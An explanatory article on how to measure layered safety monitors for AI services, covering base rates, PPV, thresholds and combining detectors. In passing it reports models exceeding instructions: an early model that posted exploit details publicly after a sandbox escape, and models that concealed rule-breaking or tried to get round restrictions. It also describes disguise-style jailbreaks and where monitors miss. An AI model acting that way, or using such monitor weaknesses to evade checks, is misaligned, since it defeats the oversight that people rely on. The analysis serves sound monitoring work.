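# Measuring the performance of layered AI monitoring systems

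## Layered monitors and the measures of a single detector

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually monitor them with automated detectors. A detector checks a piece of traffic, such as a user's message or a model's reply, for some unwanted property. Most services run several detectors, because the cheap ones make many mistakes and the accurate ones cost too much to run on everything. The detectors and the rule that turns their outputs into an action form a pipeline. Each detector, filter or review step in the pipeline is called a component.

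Engineers grade components with a few measures that doctors also use for diagnostic tests. The definitions are short, but people often misread the numbers, mostly because harmful traffic is a tiny share of all traffic and the best-known measures don't account for that share.

### One exchange and its checks

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous bacterium. An input filter screens the message before the model starts to answer, and can block it. If the message gets through, the model may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the reply, often while the text is still streaming to the user. If that classifier flags the reply (gives a positive output, whether or not it is correct), the exchange may go to a second-stage classifier, which is slower and more expensive. Human reviewers come last, and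 can read only a small part of what passes through.

Real pipelines use variations of this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast first classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second model classifies the response within a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. Automated systems and human experts also scan conversations for accounts to ban. The pipeline described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the two tiers and, for higher-risk uses, adds activation classifiers, which run on the model's internal activity while it generates text. When one of them fires, the system pauses the stream and runs a separate check, then either resumes the text or stops it for good. Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is exceeding its instructions.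 This monitor runs in parallel with the work, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes.

When a monitor flags an exchange, the service may block it, escalate it to a closer check, or just log the flag and let the exchange continue. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes separate "detected" and "filtered" output fields for some categories, so a customer can tell a detection from a block. Microsoft also monitors for abusive behaviour separately from the content filter, and in that process its authorised employees may confirm or correct the automated classification.

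The action matters because it determines how much harm a mistake does. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a two-stage system at the AI company Anthropic in which the first classifier escalates and never refuses. They could therefore let it flag far more than a blocking filter should, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Refusing one request in ten would make a chatbot close to useless, but checking that many a second time is acceptable.

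### The two-by-two table

In this example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The example assumes we have already settled what counts as harmful (the target condition), which is a hard question. Detector B flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged. Each exchange falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether B flags it.

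| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The columns give the two measures that developers usually quote. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that B flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that B does not flag (989,901 out of 999,900, or 99%). The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 1%. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) write sensitivity and specificity as probabilities conditional on the true status. If X is the true status and Y is the test result, sensitivity is Pr(Y=1 | X=1) and specificity is Pr(Y=0 | X=0).

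A reviewer looking at a flagged exchange knows the detector's verdict but not whether the exchange is harmful, so the relevant measures are calculated from the rows of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. For B it is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.89%, so the reviewer would go through about 112 flags for each harmful exchange. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmless, is 989,901 out of 989,911, or 99.999%.

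That NPV is less impressive than it looks. Because 99.99% of the traffic is harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 99.99%. B's contribution is easier to see in the share of exchanges that are harmful, which falls from one in 10,000 before screening to about one in 99,000 among those B lets through.

Two more figures come from the table's totals. Prevalence is the harmful share of all traffic, here 0.01%. The flag rate is the share that B flags, rightly or wrongly, here 1.01%. An operator can calculate the flag rate from the logs without labelling any exchanges. PPV cannot exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate, because true positives cannot outnumber harmful cases. If a first stage flags 10% of this traffic, its PPV is at most 0.1%, even if it catches every harmful exchange.

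### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the same PPV without the table. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence:

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0089$$

The numerator is the rate of correct flags, and the denominator is that rate plus the rate of false flags. Because π is so small, false flags make up most of the denominator.

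Working in odds shows more clearly what the detector and the traffic each contribute. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which for B is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Before the flag, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by 90, which gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, again a probability of 0.89%. B's flag is strong evidence, but harmful exchanges are so rare that a flagged one is still unlikely to be harmful.

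If 10% of the million exchanges are harmful and B is unchanged, B flags 90,000 of the 100,000 harmful exchanges and 9,000 of the 900,000 harmless ones, so its PPV is 90.9%. In odds, the prior of 1 to 9 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives 10 to 1. The higher share of harmful exchanges is enough to change a flag from almost certainly false to very likely correct, with no change in B's sensitivity or specificity.

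The base-rate fallacy is the error of judging a test result without regard to prevalence. An early statement of the problem for automated monitors comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, "contrary to what has previously been thought". He traced the underlying idea to articles by Matthews from 1996 and 1997, and added a worked example with plausible numbers for a monitor that runs all day on mostly innocent activity.

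Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives a fuller treatment, using a hypothetical small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouped into blocks of ten, the records make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, the security officer sees about one false alarm a day and two real ones, for a PPV of 66%. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, PPV drops only to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, however, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and PPV falls to about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

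The same asymmetry holds for detector B. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase PPV from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase PPV to 8.3%. For half its flags to be correct at the present sensitivity, B would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms in the million.

Axelsson also worried about whether operators would trust the alarms. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he extrapolated from studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, and he called for more research. Later researchers took the base-rate problem as established and studied what to do about it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive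 but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless, and proposes policies for waiting before responding.

Researchers who evaluate language-model monitors have also found that precision depends on prevalence. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of hidden manipulative intentions in other models' outputs, at first on a set in which half the cases were positive. Precision collapsed when it was recomputed for a prevalence of 5%, and the paper describes the earlier high precision as an artefact of the balanced set. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar exercise for tools that check citations in scientific papers. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 reached a PPV of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer bad references but reached 9.3%, because it raised far fewer false alarms. These figures imply likelihood ratios of roughly 2 and 5, which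 is weak evidence compared with detector B.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving AI agents, gives the clearest example of two monitors that differ far more in false positive rate than in recall. A language-model judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, while StaticGuard had a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 78%. At a prevalence of 8.1%, their PPVs are 60% and 8.9% respectively, so a flag from StaticGuard barely raises the probability that a case is bad.

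The weak point in this kind of calculation is the assumed prevalence. StepShield's 8.1% is the share of bad cases in its own test set, though the paper treats it as realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical action before it happens, assumes 8% but acknowledges that this is a rate of malicious user queries, used as the closest available proxy for model misbehaviour. Rates can be much lower in ordinary chat traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy even without other safeguards, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. At that rate, detector B would have a PPV of 4%. At the running example's rate of one in 10,000, the PPV of StepShield's better monitor would fall from 60% to about 0.2%.

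All of these calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. That is a good approximation if only the numbers of harmful and harmless cases change, but often the kinds of cases change too. Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases, so it changes when the mix does. Böttcher and colleagues cite a review of rapid COVID-19 antigen tests in which sensitivity could be as low as 34.3% in patients with symptoms and 28.6% in those without. In the evaluation of intrusion detectors that Axelsson discussed most closely, run for the US military research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise correspondingly, but he suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent background traffic.

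For AI services the two changes are likely to come together. Suppose a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) spreads and adds 100 harmful exchanges to the million, and B catches only 20 of them. B's sensitivity falls from 90% to 55%. Its PPV rises slightly, from 0.89% to 1.09%, because there is more harm to find, so anyone who watched only PPV would think the detector had improved.

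Specificity can also fall when prevalence stays the same. A detector tuned on general conversation would probably raise more false alarms on a platform for microbiologists, where harmless questions look more like harmful ones.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Each threshold setting is an operating point, and the sensitivity and specificity given so far for B describe just one of them.

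The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. Axelsson also used randomness as a sanity check on new settings. An operator can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them, so a new threshold is only worth having if its point lies above that line.

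If the check is applied to B by ignoring half its flags at random, sensitivity drops to 45% and the false positive rate to 0.5%, but the likelihood ratio is still 90 and PPV is still 0.89%. On a plot of sensitivity against false positive rate, the likelihood ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the operating point, and all points on that line have the same PPV at a given prevalence. A stricter threshold raises PPV only if it makes the line steeper. For example, if B could catch 70% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the slope would be 700 and PPV would be 6.5%, but B would miss 20 more of every 100 harmful exchanges.

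When harmful cases are rare, almost all of the curve is irrelevant. Each percentage point along the horizontal axis adds 9,999 false alarms in the running example, so any usable setting for a blocking filter is very close to the left edge. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of one of his plots at 5% and of the other at 0.01%, because the region of interest would otherwise have been too small to see. The popular summary figure, the area under the whole curve, includes all false positive rates, so a detector can score well on it through good performance at rates of 20% or 30%, where nobody would run it.

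Operators often choose a threshold by how many flags they can handle. Cunningham and colleagues set their second-stage classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks that their own testers had written. A target flag rate doesn't measure sensitivity, but it is a decent substitute for a target false positive rate as long as harmful chats are rare in the sample. For detector B, the flag rate is 1.009% and the false positive rate is 1%.

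Outsiders often cannot trace a detector's performance curve. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that closed services such as Microsoft's Azure API return no probability scores, so a developer cannot compute measures that depend on varying the threshold. The developer has only the vendor's verdicts and whatever settings the vendor offers.

### Accuracy and F1

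Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Detector B gets 989,991 exchanges right out of a million, or 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything scores higher, with 999,900 right, or 99.99%, even though it catches nothing.

The F1 score avoids that particular absurdity. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, and it leaves the huge pile of true negatives out of account. In terms of the table, it is twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus all the errors. For B that is 180 / (180 + 9,999 + 10), or 1.8%. But F1 inherits its dependence on prevalence from precision, as the figures for an unchanged detector B show:

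| Prevalence | PPV | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.89% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 62.3% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50% |

The same detector can thus have an F1 of 94% on a balanced benchmark and 2% in service, even if both measurements are correct. Bad detectors can also score well on the balanced set, where one that flags everything gets an F1 of 67%. And F1 weighs precision and recall equally, whether a false flag means a refused customer or a second check by another classifier.

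Papers on guard models, which are language models trained to screen traffic, still lead with the F1 score. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 in its main results and gives precision, recall and error rates only in an appendix. The appendix shows that one variant with an F1 of 68.8 on a test set of toxic chats has a recall of 87.9 and a precision of 56.5. A buyer looking for a first-stage screen would weigh those last two numbers very differently from one looking for a blocking filter.

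Even together, precision and recall don't determine a detector's false positive rate, which also depends on the share of positives in the test set. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives its topical classifier a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for detecting conversations about biology. Those figures imply a false positive rate of 34% if half of the test conversations were about biology, but about 4% if a tenth were. The second-stage monitor has a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, on a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall over precision. Neither precision figure applies to live traffic, where the share of positives and the mix of cases are both different.

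## What counts as a positive

GPT-5's topical classifier has a recall of 0.960, and the monitor behind it has a recall of 0.838. The two tests had different positives, so these figures don't show that the classifier is the better detector, and their product, about 80%, isn't a valid estimate of the share of dangerous conversations the pair catches. OpenAI tested the classifier on telling biology conversations from all others, and the monitor on telling dangerous content from other biology conversations. A question about photosynthesis is a positive in the classifier's test and a negative in the monitor's.

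A sensitivity figure cannot be interpreted until the tester has defined the target condition, the unit of analysis (what counts as one case) and the action that follows a flag. The figure depends on the condition and the unit, and the action determines whether it is good enough.

### Topics, requests, responses and harms

There are at least five things that a developer might want a monitor to detect, and they often come apart:

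| What happens | Sensitive topic | Harmful request | Harmful response | Successful harm | Misbehaviour by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how vaccines work and gets an explanation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A user asks for help growing a dangerous bacterium, and the model refuses | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The user rewords the request and gets a usable protocol, but never tries it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
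| A coding agent deletes a customer's files, which nobody told it to do | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Topic is the easiest kind of positive to detect, because it doesn't require inferring what the user wants. Intent is much harder, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question. OpenAI's biological taxonomy mostly sorts content by what it would enable, not by intent. Its main classes are weaponization (help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use), high-risk dual use (help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent) and low-risk dual use (general explanations). OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk class can include work on vaccines and medicines. Flagging a vaccine researcher who gets such help is therefore a true positive under this taxonomy, but would be a false positive for a detector of malicious users.

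A harmful request doesn't always lead to a harmful response, because the model may refuse or give a harmless general answer. Suppose users make 100 harmful requests, and the model on its own would refuse 80 and give harmful responses to the other 20. An input filter flags all 80 of the first group and 15 of the 20. Its sensitivity is 95% for harmful requests but only 75% for requests that would have led to a harmful response. An operator who wants to know how much the filter adds to the model's own refusals needs the 75% figure. Ordinary logs don't contain it because blocked requests never get a response, so measuring it requires sending the same requests to the model with the filter switched off.

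Even "harmful response" needs a cut-off. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write a rubric for each test question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a response as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as a response from an unguarded model. With a cut-off of a quarter, more responses would have counted as harmful, and the same classifiers would probably have had a different miss rate.

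The choice of what counts as a positive can change a result by an order of magnitude. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 biology PhDs as red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most contained some content that broke the policy, but only three contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing bioweapons.

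A chat service rarely learns whether anyone acted on a response, so people who study actual harm usually depend on outside reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that before analysts count anything, they should write down a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. In their example, the cases are conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is an AI system encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them, and the count is per calendar year.

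A search of a public incident database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some entries covered many cases, however, and the 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is sixfold counting entries and at least five-thousandfold counting harms. The entries also differed in kind. Six of the 12 concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests in which the testers had elicited the bad responses themselves.

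Whether a model's action counts as misbehaviour depends on what its user authorised. Anthropic gives an example in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. A monitor that looked only for escapes would flag the escape that the user had ordered. To identify the posts as unauthorised, it would have to compare the model's actions with the user's instructions.

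OpenAI runs separate monitors on GPT-6 Astra for misuse and for misalignment, which makes sense because either can occur without the other. A model that writes a computer worm at a user's request is following its instructions, and an agent can wipe a customer's database by mistake without anyone having misused it. A single sensitivity figure for "harmful activity" on Astra would average together two problems with different causes and probably very different rates.

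### The same flags scored twice

Suppose that 20,000 of the running example's 1,000,000 exchanges concern biology, and that all 100 harmful exchanges are among them. A topic filter flags 19,600 of the biology exchanges, including 98 of the harmful ones, and 9,800 exchanges about other things. That makes 29,400 flags, which can be scored against either target condition:

| | Scored for "biology" | Scored for "harmful" |
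|---|---|---|
| True positives | 19,600 | 98 |
| False positives | 9,800 | 29,302 |
| Misses | 400 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 98% |
| Specificity | 99% | 97.1% |
| PPV | 67% | 0.33% |

Two out of three flags are correct in one column and one out of 300 in the other, although the filter's output is the same in both. Improving the filter would barely raise the second figure. A perfect biology filter would flag all 20,000 biology exchanges and nothing else, but its PPV for harm would still be only 0.5%.

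The filter's 97.1% specificity for harm is an average over two very different groups of harmless exchanges. The filter flags 1% of those unrelated to biology and 98% of those about biology (19,502 of 19,900), which is the same rate as for harmful biology exchanges. So within biology, a flag gives no information about harm. The filter is useful as a harm detector only on the assumption that harmful exchanges are about biology.

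Sensitivity is 98% in both columns only because I assumed that the filter catches harmful biology as often as other biology. But the 400 biology exchanges it misses could include all 100 harmful ones or none of them. So a filter with 98% sensitivity for biology could have any sensitivity for harmful biology from 0% to 100%.

Attackers also have a reason to disguise harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the model called reagents "food flavorings", and one in which the user phrased a question about making hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". A topic filter might do very well when tested on ordinary chemistry questions and still miss both kinds of attack.

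### What happens after a flag

This topic filter would be terrible for blocking, because it would refuse 29,302 harmless exchanges to stop 98 harmful ones, and biologists could hardly use the service. It is useful as a first stage that escalates exchanges to a second. It clears 970,600 exchanges, only two of them harmful, and raises the harmful share from 0.01% of all exchanges to 0.33% of those that reach the second stage.

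OpenAI's two-tier design relies on this difference. On Astra, OpenAI runs more than one kind of topical classifier and escalates content if any of them flags it. This makes false escalations more common, but a user whose harmless question goes to the second tier may never notice.

The figures to look at for a first stage are its escalation rate and its sensitivity to the harm that the later stage is meant to stop. Its misses matter most, because those exchanges never reach the second stage. Its false positives mostly add computing. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues that escalates about a tenth of its traffic, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. If the first stage uses one unit per exchange, the second adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share they report. Doubling the escalation rate to 20% would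 raise the total from 1.3 units to 1.6, or by 23%.

A last stage that blocks has to meet a stricter standard. If its false positive rate doubles, twice as many users are wrongly refused, and no later check can correct the mistake. Its negatives are also harder to classify, because the easy ones never reach it.

The action can also depend on who the user is. The probes that monitor Mythos Preview for cyber misuse (small classifiers that read the model's internal activity) sort exchanges into three categories, which Anthropic defines by how often the use is innocent:

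| Category | Anthropic's expectation | Example | Plan for general-release models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Benign uses are very rare | Developing computer worms | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Some benign uses, but offensive use could do significant harm | Developing exploits | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Benign uses are frequent, with some potential for harm | Detecting vulnerabilities | No stated plan to block |

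For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic chose not to block in any of the three categories. It had restricted the model to vetted partners, who were using it to find and fix security holes, and blocking exploit development would have stopped much of that work. The probes' flags were used only for monitoring. An outsider who knew a probe's sensitivity for exploit development could not work out from it how many attacks the probe prevented, because it blocked none in that release.

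Anthropic has since used the same idea for a wider release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the generally available one, has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for vetted security workers. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under the vetted-access ones. The vetted-access safeguards were looser because OpenAI had decided that these requests, from these users, were mostly legitimate. Scoring both configurations against one list of "harmful" requests would make this intended difference look like a failure of the safeguards.

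### From exchanges to accounts

A detector can work on a token (a word or piece of a word), a message, an exchange, a conversation or an account, and its error rates depend on the unit. Cunningham and colleagues had labels for whole exchanges, but their probes have to score every token while the model is still writing. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, about 1% of harmless thousand-token replies would trigger at least one. The researchers trained the probes on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't flag a whole exchange.

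The same arithmetic applies to users. Take a false flag rate of 0.05% per exchange, which is about the rate at which the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged real traffic. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one false flag in n exchanges is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^n$$

This is 5% for 100 exchanges, 39% for 1,000, and over 99% for 10,000. A rate that looks negligible per exchange would therefore affect a large minority of regular users and nearly all of the heaviest ones.

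Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. People ask about the same subjects day after day, in the same style, and often paste in the same documents. If a classifier reads each reply along with the earlier conversation, the same passage may cause a false flag on every turn. In the topic-filter example, someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges about biology gets about 980 flags, while someone who never mentions biology gets about 10. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would switch a Fable 5 user to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is an impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, biologists bear most of those errors.

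Clustering changes who gets false flags, but not the average number of them. Suppose 1,000 harmless users have 1,000 exchanges each, and the detector raises 500 false flags in total. If the errors are independent, about 390 users get at least one flag. If all the errors fall on 20 biologists, they get 25 flags each and the other 980 users get none.

Whether errors are independent or clustered matters for rules that act on accounts. If errors are independent, a service that bans anyone with three flags would wrongly ban about 14 of the 1,000 users, and raising the limit to five would cut that to about one user in 6,000. With the clustered errors, the service would ban all 20 biologists under either limit. An operator who set the limit from the exchange-level rate would wrongly think that raising it had solved the problem.

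Misses also cluster, because a jailbreak that has worked once will often work again. If misses were independent, a user who made five harmful requests would have a one in 100,000 chance of escaping detection every time, at a sensitivity of 90% per exchange. OpenAI says it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. I find this convincing for attackers who have to find a new trick for each question, since they will probably be detected along the way. The argument is much weaker for attackers with a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests without redesign. Their chance of escaping five times could be close to their chance of escaping once.

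An account is not always the right unit either. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow, and it assesses cyber risk at the level of operations and campaigns. Every exchange in such a campaign could be a true negative even though the campaign itself is an undetected positive. Business customers present the opposite problem, because one account can hold traffic from thousands of people. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, a customer with 100,000 harmless exchanges a day would receive about 50 false flags daily. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person instead of the whole business.

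Sometimes the product limits the choice of unit. Some requests to Astra through OpenAI's API have no lasting conversation identifier, so the misalignment monitor can still check them and send alerts, but it cannot join them into a complete record of what the agent did.

Published rates of model misbehaviour are hard to compare for similar reasons. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then tried to conceal it in under 0.001% of interactions. It also reports that its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, it reports attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored completions. If each transcript had 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% of completions could mean that anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of transcripts were affected, depending on how concentrated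 the bad completions were. The behaviours differ as well as the units, so we can't tell from these figures which model behaves better. The true rates could also be higher, because the figures include only what the monitoring found.

### Setting a threshold by cost

Once the condition, unit and action are fixed, there is a simple rule for where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the detector knows. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a harmful one, each measured against the right decision. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

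$$p \cdot C_{FN} > (1 - p) \cdot C_{FP}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the service should act when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is far worse, it should act at a much lower probability of harm.

To see how the action changes the answer, suppose hypothetically that wrongly blocking an exchange costs the service $10 in lost goodwill and missing a harmful one costs $1,000. Blocking is then worthwhile only when the probability of harm exceeds 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. Detector B's flags have a PPV of 0.89%, so blocking all of them would be a slight mistake, costing $99,990 in false blocks to avert $90,000 of harm.

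Human review has a lower threshold. Suppose a reviewer costs $2 per exchange, always decides correctly, and acts in time to prevent the harm. Reviewing a harmful exchange averts $1,000 of harm, so the threshold is 2 / 1,000, or 0.2%. B's flags are well above that, and reviewing all 10,089 of them would cost about $20,000 and avert the same $90,000 of harm. Even the topic filter's flags, at 0.33%, would be worth reviewing. If reviewers caught only half of the harmful exchanges, the threshold would double to 0.4% and the topic filter's flags would no longer qualify.

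The rule also explains why a first stage can flag exchanges so readily. If an automated second check cost one cent and were always right, it would be worth running on any exchange with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The average exchange in the example is ten times that likely to be harmful. Only two of the 970,600 exchanges that the topic filter clears are harmful, a rate well below the threshold, so the service can skip checking them. Skipping them saves about $9,700 in checks and puts $2,000 at risk.

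PPV is only a rough guide to applying the rule, because it averages over every flag. Some of the exchanges B flags will have a much higher than 0.89% chance of being harmful, and it may be right to block those and review the rest. To do this, the operator needs scores that match real probabilities, and raw classifier scores often don't. Suppose a classifier was trained on data that was half harmful, and its scores are accurate for such data. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%, which is too low even for human review.

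The cost of a miss, C_FN, is the hardest input to estimate. If it were $1 million instead of $1,000, the threshold for blocking would fall to about one in 100,000. The average exchange is above that before any detector has run, so under the rule the service would refuse everything it had not already cleared. This isn't absurd for a truly catastrophic risk, but the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well. C_FN should be the expected damage from one missed exchange, which allows for the chance that the user does nothing with the answer, fails, or could have found it elsewhere. If OpenAI is right that a bioweapons attacker needs help many times, the cost of missing one exchange is much smaller than the cost of missing the whole account.

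p also depends on what the service already knows about the account. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. The rule supports this even if the costs stay the same. If one in 100 exchanges on such an account is harmful, instead of one in 10,000, a flag from detector B means a 48% chance of harm instead of 0.89%, which easily justifies blocking.

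## How the error rates of several detectors combine

At the hypothetical costs in the last example, a flag from detector B was not quite reliable enough to justify a block. A service that also runs detector A (sensitivity 95%, specificity 90%) can use A's verdict on the same exchange to judge which of B's flags are more likely to be correct. How much this helps depends on whether A and B make their mistakes on the same exchanges, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

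### The AND and OR rules

A pipeline that uses the AND rule flags an exchange only if every detector flags it, while one that uses the OR rule flags an exchange if any detector does. Medical writers often call the AND rule "believe the negative" and the OR rule "believe the positive".

The simplest calculation assumes that the detectors are conditionally independent. For two detectors, A and B, this means that B is equally likely to flag a harmful exchange whether or not A flags it, and that the same holds for harmless exchanges. Two good detectors can meet this assumption and still agree often across all traffic, because both respond to harm. The assumption fails if they agree more than chance would predict among harmful exchanges alone or among harmless exchanges alone.

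With independence, the probabilities multiply:

$$Se_{AND} = Se_A \cdot Se_B \qquad Sp_{AND} = 1 - (1 - Sp_A)(1 - Sp_B)$$

$$Se_{OR} = 1 - (1 - Se_A)(1 - Se_B) \qquad Sp_{OR} = Sp_A \cdot Sp_B$$

An AND pipeline catches a harmful exchange only if both detectors catch it, and wrongly flags a harmless one only if both are wrong. For OR it is the other way round. In the running example of 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the results are:

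| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 90% | 100,085 | 0.09% |
| B alone | 90% | 99% | 10,089 | 0.89% |
| A AND B | 85.5% | 99.9% | 1,085 | 7.9% |
| A OR B | 99.5% | 89.1% | 109,089 | 0.09% |

AND raises about 9,000 fewer false flags than B alone but catches 4.5 fewer harmful exchanges. OR catches 4.5 more harmful exchanges than A alone but raises about 9,000 more false flags. Böttcher and colleagues recommend AND for rare conditions, because false positives are then the main source of error. However, they aimed to save tests and raise PPV, and a service for which one missed harmful exchange is worse than thousands of false flags could reasonably choose OR.

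Splitting the traffic by the two verdicts shows where these figures come from:

| Flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5 | 999.9 | 7.9% |
| B only | 4.5 | 8,999.1 | 0.05% |
| A only | 9.5 | 98,990.1 | 0.0096% |
| Neither | 0.5 | 890,910.9 | 0.00006% |

An exchange that A flags and B clears is slightly less likely to be harmful than an average exchange, because B's clearance outweighs A's flag. B's flags include a small group that A also flags, which is worth acting on, and a large group that A clears, which is nearly all harmless. At the hypothetical costs used before ($10 for a wrong block, $2 for a review, $1,000 for a miss), the service should block exchanges that both detectors flag, but those that only B flags are not worth a human review.

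### In series or all at once

A service can run both detectors on every exchange and combine the verdicts, or run one first and run the second only where its verdict could change the outcome. The decisions are identical as long as each detector gives the same verdict either way. Under AND, an exchange that A doesn't flag goes unflagged whatever B's verdict, so the service doesn't need to run B on it.

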